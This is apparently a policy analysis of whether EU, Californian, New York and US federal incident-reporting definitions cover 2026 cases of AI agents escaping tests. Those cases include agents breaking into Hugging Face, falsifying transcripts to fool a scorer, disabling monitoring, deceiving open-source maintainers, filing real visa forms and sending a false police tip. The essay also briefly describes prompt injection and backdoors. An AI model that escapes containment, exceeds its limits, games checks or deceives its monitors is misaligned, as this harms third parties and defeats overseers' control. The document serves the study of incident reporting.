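Anselm Küsters, of the think tank cep, doubts that the breach of Hugging Face was reportable. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption applies because the model was unreleased and the test internal, and that Article 55 binds only providers of models already on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, supports this with the Act's definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or prototyping before release, and its definition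 of a provider covers only those who place a model on the market. Even without the exemption, then, an unreleased model seems not to count as a general-purpose model, nor its developer as a provider.

Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it. He notes that aviation has dealt with the same difficulty by having independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. He wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that arise in testing.

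The Commission is less willing to accept that unreleased models fall outside the Act. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. A Commission official also told Euronews, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

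These two arguments would lead to different duties. If internal use is enough to trigger the duty to report, OpenAI may have to report what an unreleased model does inside its own research network, provided the harm is serious. If the duty requires an escape with effects in the EU, it depends on where the agent goes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, since a company with a five-day deadline needs to know whether it must report before the Commission has assessed the case.

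### Three cases under both duties

The table applies each element to three of the 2026 cases. The row on the Code matters only for companies that signed it.

| Element | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system (Article 73) | No | No sign of one | No |
| Model on the EU market (Article 55) | GPT-5.6 Sol yes, research model disputed | Model not known | GPT-5.6 Sol yes, Mythos 5 not established |
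| Incident or malfunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm listed in Article 3(49) | Possibly, if the copied data was personal | None shown | None found |
| Causal link to the harm | Yes | Yes, if there was harm | – |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code) | Yes | Depends on the files | No, the known attempts failed |
| **Article 73 report required** | No | No | No |
| **Article 55 report required** | Doubtful under the Act, probable under the Code | Unlikely on the known facts | No |

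Article 73 does not apply in any of these cases because its first condition, that the system be high-risk, is not met. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the product it belongs to or the use its provider intends for it, and a hacking test is not a high-risk use. An agent can therefore break into a company's production systems without legally being high-risk.

The dispute about unreleased models under Article 55 matters less for the Hugging Face incident because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* points this out and says Sol's provider therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. Küsters considers only the unreleased model. OpenAI could reply that Sol played a smaller part and that customers don't use the model for hacking tests. But OpenAI set up the test itself, so it could hardly call that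 use unforeseeable.

The harm is harder to establish. Nobody died, and there is no evidence of irreversible disruption. The code and data that the agents copied remained usable, so the event does not meet the Commission's test for harm to property. The remaining ground is an infringement of fundamental rights. If the private user data that the agents copied included personal data on many people, the event could involve a large-scale breach of data-protection law.

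This would have been hard to judge at first. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, dates from the day of OpenAI's announcement and records no theft of customer data. OpenAI described the copying in its later technical report. The monitor still classed the event as an incident because the attack had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The event meets the OECD's basic definition, which requires only disruption, but not the European test of irreversible disruption.

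The Code fits the case much better, because agents broke into production systems and took credentials, which is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, would have expired on 25 July.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. Calling this incident reportable goes a little further than the Act's text supports, because it is uncertain whether a listed harm occurred and most of the activity came from an unreleased model. The Code probably did require a report, through a category that the Act does not contain. If a company that had not signed the Code caused an identical breach using only an unreleased model, the AI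 Office would have much weaker grounds to require a report.

Whether the Medicare case meets the definition depends on facts that are not public. Opening a file does not disrupt an insurance scheme, and nobody has said what the files contained. The harm occurred in Australia, and although Article 3(49) does not require harm to occur in the EU, its fundamental rights branch covers only breaches of obligations under EU law. Those obligations would seldom protect an Australian agency's records.

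The most alarming behaviour in the UK test is the one that most clearly fails to meet the definition, because AISI found no resulting harm. According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, AISI called it the first case of AI deception at this level against real individuals. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and users had installed it, the event could have become a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, and perhaps also a serious incident under the Act.

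### How OpenAI has applied the threshold

A further case shows how a company applies these rules when nobody has told it where the threshold lies. Independent researchers say that in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw there. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

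In the other event, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Hennis finds that none of the listed harms clearly applies, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account identifies a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and filling a dormant wiki with messages falls well short of serious harm to property. The OECD's wording includes harm to communities, which would give the wiki's users some basis for arguing that it covers the event.

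Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki anyway. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, answering questions about the case, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Bénin Web TV's *L'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* and Hennis both took this to be a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The quotes from Regnier don't show which event the report covered, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

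If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported its most serious known incident and neither of the other two. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. The text supports that reading for the wiki incident, at least. For RubyGems, the duty to report depends on whether the agents' alleged attempts succeeded, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The AI Office can ask for that evidence, and in late August it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, described to MLex as the height of the office's powers. But to punish a company for not reporting an incident, the office would have to show that the incident was serious under a definition it has not yet explained for these models.

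## Critical safety incident: the definitions in US state law

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but California officials say it had no duty to tell its home state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to report every "critical safety incident". New York has adopted the same definition of that term, and Illinois has passed a related law.

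SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Europe's dispute over unreleased models matters less here, because California's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model, so incidents inside a company can qualify. Most of the 2026 events do not qualify because they were not severe enough.

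### The four branches of California's definition

The statute's text, which an archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats any of these events as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
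- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

The part of the definition that covers model weights requires an injury, though not a serious one. One person's broken wrist would be enough, but if nobody is hurt, a developer does not have to report the theft of an entire model. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report the same theft within five days.

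Loss of control, which SB 53 does not define, also counts only if it kills or injures someone. An agent that leaves its test environment and works undetected for weeks is out of control in any ordinary sense, yet this branch requires no report until someone is hurt. This requirement poorly suits agents that work on websites and networks, because the harm they cause there is mostly to data, money and other people's systems.

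The branch on catastrophic risk can apply without any death or injury, because property damage may be enough. But its threshold is enormous. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An earlier draft set the number of deaths at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The harm must also come from the model doing one of three things:

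- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

All of this harm has to arise from "a single incident", a phrase that SB 53 leaves undefined. Suppose agents built on one model cause $2 million in damage at each of 600 companies over a month. The losses total $1.2 billion, which exceeds the threshold if they count as one incident. If they count as 600 incidents, each is far below it. The developer is the first to decide how to count them, and it has an obvious reason to count them separately.

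Only the deception branch requires no harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer who tests whether a model will lie to its monitors doesn't have to report it if the model lies. A model that deceives its monitors during a mathematics exam could still fall under this branch, because the exam wasn't designed to provoke deception.

The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that catches its model disabling a monitor therefore has to judge whether the deception makes a disaster at the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold materially more likely. No agreed method exists for making that forecast.

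### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before finishing its investigation.

Under SB 53, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and three of the definition's four branches require harm to have happened. If an agent had taken over the controls of a chemical plant without yet hurting anyone, the 24-hour rule would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer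 in the way the statute describes, though other laws might require a warning.

A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The summary will be of little use if very few events qualify.

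### Why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify

California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The likely reason is that the law sets what Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as "a high bar": deaths, injuries or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.

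The state's position is hard to dispute on three branches. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but no injuries were reported. Without an injury, copying a model's weights would not have counted either. The attack was the kind of event the catastrophic-risk branch describes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it was far too small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It is very hard to see how that could add up to a loss of $1 billion.

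The deception branch is harder to apply, and Jefferson Public Radio's summary of the law omits it. METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking and was not "designed to elicit" lies to OpenAI. It is less clear whether the agents subverted OpenAI's monitoring. They were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had apparently never built, but they corrupted a real record of their actions in the process.

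The remaining condition is that the manner of the deception shows increased catastrophic risk. Changing a few lines in a test transcript shows much less about that risk than the break-in does, so the state's conclusion is defensible, although a stricter official could have read the provision the other way. The evidence also came late, as METR published its findings five days after Politico reported on 21 August that the event fell outside California's rules. The 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that learns of such deception weeks after a breach would still have 15 days to report it.

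A later disclosure may fit this branch better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did so in ordinary internal work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. A reporting duty would still depend on whether the agents used deception and how much they increased the risk of catastrophe.

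On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws for unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting duty. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

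### Too high, or deliberately high?

SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, defined reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of mass harm. The bill would also have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, and made liability for harm clearer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake.

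Wiener was more positive about SB 53 before the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he said in February 2026 that the law focused on transparency but was still pro-innovation, and that it would make a good national standard, though it was too soon to judge its effectiveness.

There are good reasons for a narrow definition. The Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as a "light-touch" law that relies on transparency, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly out of concern that it would restrict innovation. An emergency office also has limited time and could miss a real emergency among dozens of reports of minor escapes. A company may prefer a narrow duty for legal reasons too, because a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building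 Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Keeping reports out of public records doesn't remove the legal risk, because SB 53 allows the Attorney General to handle them.

The lawsuit gives a rough idea of how many reports a lower threshold might produce. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents had slipped out of its control over 80 times in tests, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, 80 short reports from one of the world's largest developers would hardly overwhelm a state office. The number of cases left unpublished is also a good argument against letting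 the company choose which ones to report.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

OpenAI itself asked California for a stronger law on 21 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as model behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential data belonging to that party. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

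In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) calls OpenAI's request the first by a major AI laboratory to change the law, which she says the company once opposed. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* interprets the request as a change of emphasis more than a reversal, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but did not name SB 53.

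The proposal is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because the word "could" would include failed attempts. But the quoted wording covers only monitoring for such conduct by developers, not reporting it. Even if it were used to define reportable events, it would cover only some of what happened in 2026. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify. The visa applications would not, because the agent filled in a public form and had no security controls to bypass. The false police tip would not qualify either, because it compromised nobody's confidential information.

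Newsom went further on 18 September, when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Among other things, the agencies had to consider a definition of critical safety incident that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covered those that large developers had recently reported.

The resulting report recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends independent testing and giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns. OpenAI could have met a 48-hour deadline fairly easily in the Hugging Face case, because it announced the breach the day after tracing it to its own agents. A reporting duty triggered by deception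 would be much harder to meet in 48 hours if finding the deception took weeks of reading transcripts. A short deadline works best with a trigger that staff can recognise immediately, such as an agent entering someone else's system.

The recommendations are not binding (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), and no amendment had passed by late November. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. If they don't act in time, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

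Changing SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident" would almost certainly take a vote of the legislature. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not "critical safety incident". The Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply through a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter, but this would not change the state definition.

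Some of the law's effect will depend on how officials handle the reports they do receive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 co-authors, offers guidance on putting SB 53 into practice, including how to triage information about incidents. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma, since acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence, and the report concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports this conclusion, because SB 53 did not require a report on it even though it was the year's clearest evidence of AI risks. A proposal from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, would make near misses reportable as well.

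### New York and Illinois

New York nearly adopted a much broader definition. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed both chambers in June 2025, used the term "safety incident". This covered a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, stolen or escaped model weights, unauthorised use, and critical failures of a developer's controls. Each counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which the bill set at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

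That version would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company and OpenAI's controls had clearly failed. OpenAI could still have disputed the increased risk of critical harm, but that dispute would have been about everything the agents did, including the break-in, not just their deception.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced it. The compromise adopted much of that text but kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final version uses California's four-branch definition of a critical safety incident, so the original bill's branch on autonomous behaviour is gone. The act takes effect on 1 January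 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher.

The 72-hour deadline survived, but accounts from December 2025 differ on when the 72 hours begin. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) and Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), they begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred. City & State (2025) reports that a reasonable belief is enough, and describes this as a concession legislators won from the governor. A company that doesn't have to report until it has made a determination can delay the report by delaying its conclusion, while the reasonable-belief standard requires it to report while it is still investigating.

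New York has a much shorter deadline than California for the same few events. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Ziosi et al. describe the Illinois framework as inspired by SB 53. Neither account mentions a different definition of a reportable incident.

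### The 2026 cases under state law

California's definition fits the other cases even less well than it fits the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 counts only deception of the developer. In the UK test, which involved the year's most elaborate known deception, the agent deceived open-source maintainers and members of the public. The false tip might have misled the Philadelphia police, but it was not an attempt to mislead Anthropic.

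The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. If training it took no more than 10²⁶ operations, it is not a frontier model. SB 53 would then only encourage Anthropic to report what the model did, even though a less powerful model can submit a form just as easily as a more powerful one.

The verdicts below are based on publicly known facts. They also apply under New York's final definition, although New York's law was not yet in force when these events happened.

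| Case | Weights taken or altered, with injury | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control, with injury | Deception of the developer | Report required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No injury | Far below the threshold | Control lost, no injury | Arguable | No, according to California |
| UK test | No injury | No | No injury | No, the agent deceived outsiders | No |
| Anthropic: breaches | No injury | No | No injury | None reported | No |
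| Anthropic: web forms | No injury | No | No injury | None reported | No |
| Medicare portal | No injury | No | No injury | None reported | No |
| Meta and Google models | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | No sign of a duty |

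## Control incident: an agent departing from its instructions

California's definition mostly requires harm, but a US federal definition published on 16 October 2026 does not. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document gives organisations that train or test highly capable agents ten voluntary practices for dealing with what it calls a control incident.

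### The definition, term by term

An occurrence is a control incident if it meets all of these conditions:

- one or more agents acted;
- their actions were "significant";
- their actions were "uninstructed";
- the actions compromised "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures";
- the operator had imposed those limits to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

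The actions can happen during development, evaluation or use, and they "may or may not affect an external party". An escape from a test therefore counts, though whether it does under the EU AI Act is still disputed. Events that stay inside the company count too. OpenAI's agents gained extensive control of its research infrastructure in July, and that would have been a control incident even if no agent had reached Hugging Face. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions at four AI companies between July and October. Only about half reached an outside party, so a definition that required external effects would exclude the rest.

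The definition applies equally to a single agent and to the 700 that attacked Hugging Face. An agent also doesn't have to run on a large model, because the agencies define agents as taking actions on their own in service of a goal and set no minimum computing power. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore qualifies, though it may be too small for SB 53 to cover. It is less certain that anyone would apply the practices to it, because the agencies wrote them mainly for tests of highly capable agents on long tasks.

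The agencies do not define "significant". They say that severity can depend on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, and they leave a common severity score to future work. Until then, each organisation is supposed to set its own criteria, so two companies could classify the same event differently. "Significant" applies to the action rather than its result, so an agent that disables its own monitor for a minute has done something significant even if it then does nothing else.

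An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Instructions from anyone else don't count. In the UK test, later agents found and followed instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. The earlier agent was not the operator and not obviously an adversary, so under a literal reading of the definition, the later agents' actions were uninstructed. The false police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the agent to carry out example tasks on random web pages, and submitting a form is arguably one such task, but nobody told the agent to invent a memory of a suspect.

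The limits must also be set by the operator. A website's terms of use count only if the operator has made them part of the agent's task. If a company orders its agent to break into a competitor's database, the break-in may be a crime, but it is not a control incident because the agent is following its instructions. In Irregular's tests of models from Meta and Google, Irregular was the operator, so its limits are the ones that count.

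### The AI as source and not as target

Earlier US work mostly dealt with attacks on AI systems. In 2024 CISA held an exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, it focused on incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems and information connected to it. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) set out several roles that AI can play in an incident. Of these, the role of victim or target fitted the working definition NIST shared with CISA.

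In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The two can overlap. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. If human thieves steal a model's weights, that is only a cybersecurity incident, because no AI agent took part. The agencies also list control incidents that need not involve hacking, such as agents operating machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission. The dental practice's €4,000 glove order would count as an unauthorised payment.

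The boundary is not always clear. The US statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote for comparison, also includes violations of law, security policies and acceptable-use policies. If the State Department's website forbids automated applications, the visa forms could count as a cybersecurity incident under that definition, even though the agent did not break into any system.

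NIST will have to deal with the same boundary when it revises its main guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, first published in 2004 and last revised in 2025. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering two sets of guidance: a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a "possible" Part B on misuse and unintended actions. Control incidents would fit in Part B, which NIST has not yet committed to producing. NIST also intends to look at its guidance on keeping logs and to set up a community of organisations to exchange lessons from incidents. It has given no deadlines for this work.

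The mandate for this work predates the 2026 incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) traces it to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine in the public and private sectors. The plan's stated concern was that AI systems might fail and disrupt critical services, which is closer to the European idea of a serious incident than to an agent exceeding its instructions.

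### When an attacker gives the instructions

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if its operator had written them. A backdoored model is one that someone has trained to misbehave when it receives a secret signal. In both cases the agencies consider the agent's actions instructed, so they do not treat them as "the primary cause" of a control incident.

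The guidance doesn't explain at length why it separates control incidents from attacks, but the reason is fairly clearly that they need different responses. National Law Review's test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. If the glove wholesaler's page contains hidden text that tells visiting agents to place an order, the practice needs to block the page and perhaps call the police. If there was no hidden text and the agent simply decided that stocks were low, the fault lies in the model or its set-up, and it could recur at every practice that uses the same agent. Measuring how often models go wrong on their own also requires keeping these events apart, and attacks on AI systems already have a category.

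However, investigators often can't tell at first which of the two has happened. Both orders look identical on the practice's card statement. To find the hidden text, someone has to read the full record of what the agent saw. That record may no longer exist, and the page may have changed since. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent had broken in or whether a person had sent it. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its own runs and still changed its explanation of them between July and September.

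If a company must rule out an attacker before it can call something a control incident, even an honest company may take weeks to report one, and a company reluctant to report has a reason to keep suspecting an attacker. TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot. The objection is sound, though the author's company sells security services and gains from such worries.

Some events will have both causes. An attacker's hidden text might tell the agent to order one box of gloves, and the agent might then, without being told to, delete the confirmation email so that nobody notices. The phrase "primary cause" allows the deletion to be treated as a control incident, but provides no method for separating the deletion from the order.

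The exclusion is useful for sorting incidents after an investigation, but it would work badly as a reporting trigger. A binding rule should require operators to report any significant departure they cannot yet explain, and let them add the cause later.

### Implicit limits and the visa forms

The word "implicit" does much to stop a careless operator from escaping the definition by setting no limits, and the visa applications show how.

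Hoefer identifies them with the practice-form case that Anthropic described without naming the agency. In that case, the practice copy failed to load, and the agent submitted the real form instead. Published accounts mention no instruction against using the live site. But an operator that supplies a practice form doesn't want real applications, so staying off the live site is part of the task. Unauthorised contact with outsiders is also one of the agencies' examples.

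The action's significance is less obvious because the applications came to nothing, but the agent made 20 submissions to a government in someone's name or no one's, and a company would have trouble calling that trivial. Later reporting by the New York Times, cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, dates the applications to between May and August 2026, so the longest delay before Anthropic told the department was probably about five months rather than 14.

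Other implicit limits are much harder to establish. They could be whatever the operator had in mind or whatever a competent person would have inferred from the task, and the guidance doesn't specify which. Under the first reading, the operator can decide after the event whether there was an incident, and nobody can contradict it. Under the second, an outsider who sees the instructions can check the answer. The visa forms count under both readings. But competent people could disagree about Mythos 5 using access tokens it had found to query a government property map. A keen researcher might have thought this resourceful, while a security engineer would have thought it plainly off limits.

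The agencies recommend that operators tell agents the scope of the task and any restrictions on it, which would make many implicit limits explicit. AISI had given no instruction to leave real people alone, so its case also depends on an implicit limit. The table applies the definition to all the cases, using the public facts.

| Case | Limit that the agents crossed | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
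| Hugging Face | Explicit: controls meant to keep the agents off the internet | Yes |
| UK test | Implicit: the task was to attack simulated networks, not real people | Yes |
| Anthropic: breaches | Implicit: the prompt described a simulation but set no limits on the search | Yes |
| Anthropic: visa forms | Implicit: the task was to fill in a practice copy | Yes, if 20 incomplete forms are significant |
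| Anthropic: police tip | Unclear: the agent had broad instructions to try tasks on web pages | Arguable |
| Medicare portal | Not known, as OpenAI's instructions are not public | Probably |
| Meta and Google models | Irregular's limits, which are not public | Probably |

This result is far better than those from the European and Californian definitions. Entries are doubtful mostly because information about what the operator had told its agent is missing, and only the operator can supply it.

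### What the agencies ask companies to report

Three of the ten practices concern reporting, and National Law Review summarises them. The first is to notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, even those who were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the Modal customer whose application the agents broke into. Companies should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' investigators.

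The second is to notify the government. Companies should first meet any existing legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The agencies then invite them to share details with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, which are events with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming control incidents. These voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. An ordinary breach report could describe the stolen credentials at Hugging Face accurately without mentioning that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

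The third is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, separates information sharing from incident reporting, while the second practice combines them. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. By this standard, most of what the agencies ask for on control incidents is information sharing, and the formal reports are those that other laws already require.

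TechRadar objects that the guidance neglects victims. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but none of the organisations affected in 2026 was doing either at the time. The objection is partly unfair, since notifying affected parties is one of the ten practices, and the agencies also want companies to set up channels for outsiders to report a stray agent. But a victim cannot make a company follow either recommendation.

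### Two other ways to define the event

Proposals from outside the three agencies handle intent and permission differently. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting scheme proposed in August 2026, would not exempt an event for being unintended. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not justify leaving out the Hugging Face breach by saying it never told its agents to attack anyone. The company would also not have to determine whether the breach was intended before reporting it.

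SAFE is a proposal, so its deadlines of four business days, 30 days and 90 days are not binding. The shortest is four to six calendar days, depending on whether a weekend falls within it. That is about the same as the five days Europe's Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach, and much shorter than California's 15 days.

Under an academic proposal from 2025, an event counts as an incident if it bears on a claim in the developer's safety argument. The developer writes this argument before the system goes into use, as a structured case, built from specific claims, that the system is safe enough. Suppose the maker of the glove agent has claimed that the agent cannot spend money without a person's approval. The €4,000 order contradicts that claim, so it is an incident whatever the gloves cost and whether or not the wholesaler takes them back.

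Defining incidents as violations of claims in a safety argument has an advantage over relying on implicit limits, because the standard is written down before anything goes wrong. It could also give an earlier warning. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet access. If the company had made the same claim in a safety argument, the first connection to a real website would have counted as an incident, before any agent had broken into anything.

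But a developer that makes fewer or vaguer claims has less to report, an incentive acknowledged in the proposal. A developer could replace "cannot spend money without approval" with "is designed to seek approval", and the glove order would no longer contradict any claim. The incentive would be weaker if a regulator or customer had to accept the argument before the system went into use, since a developer with few firm claims might fail to persuade them.

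### The White House's demand for disclosure

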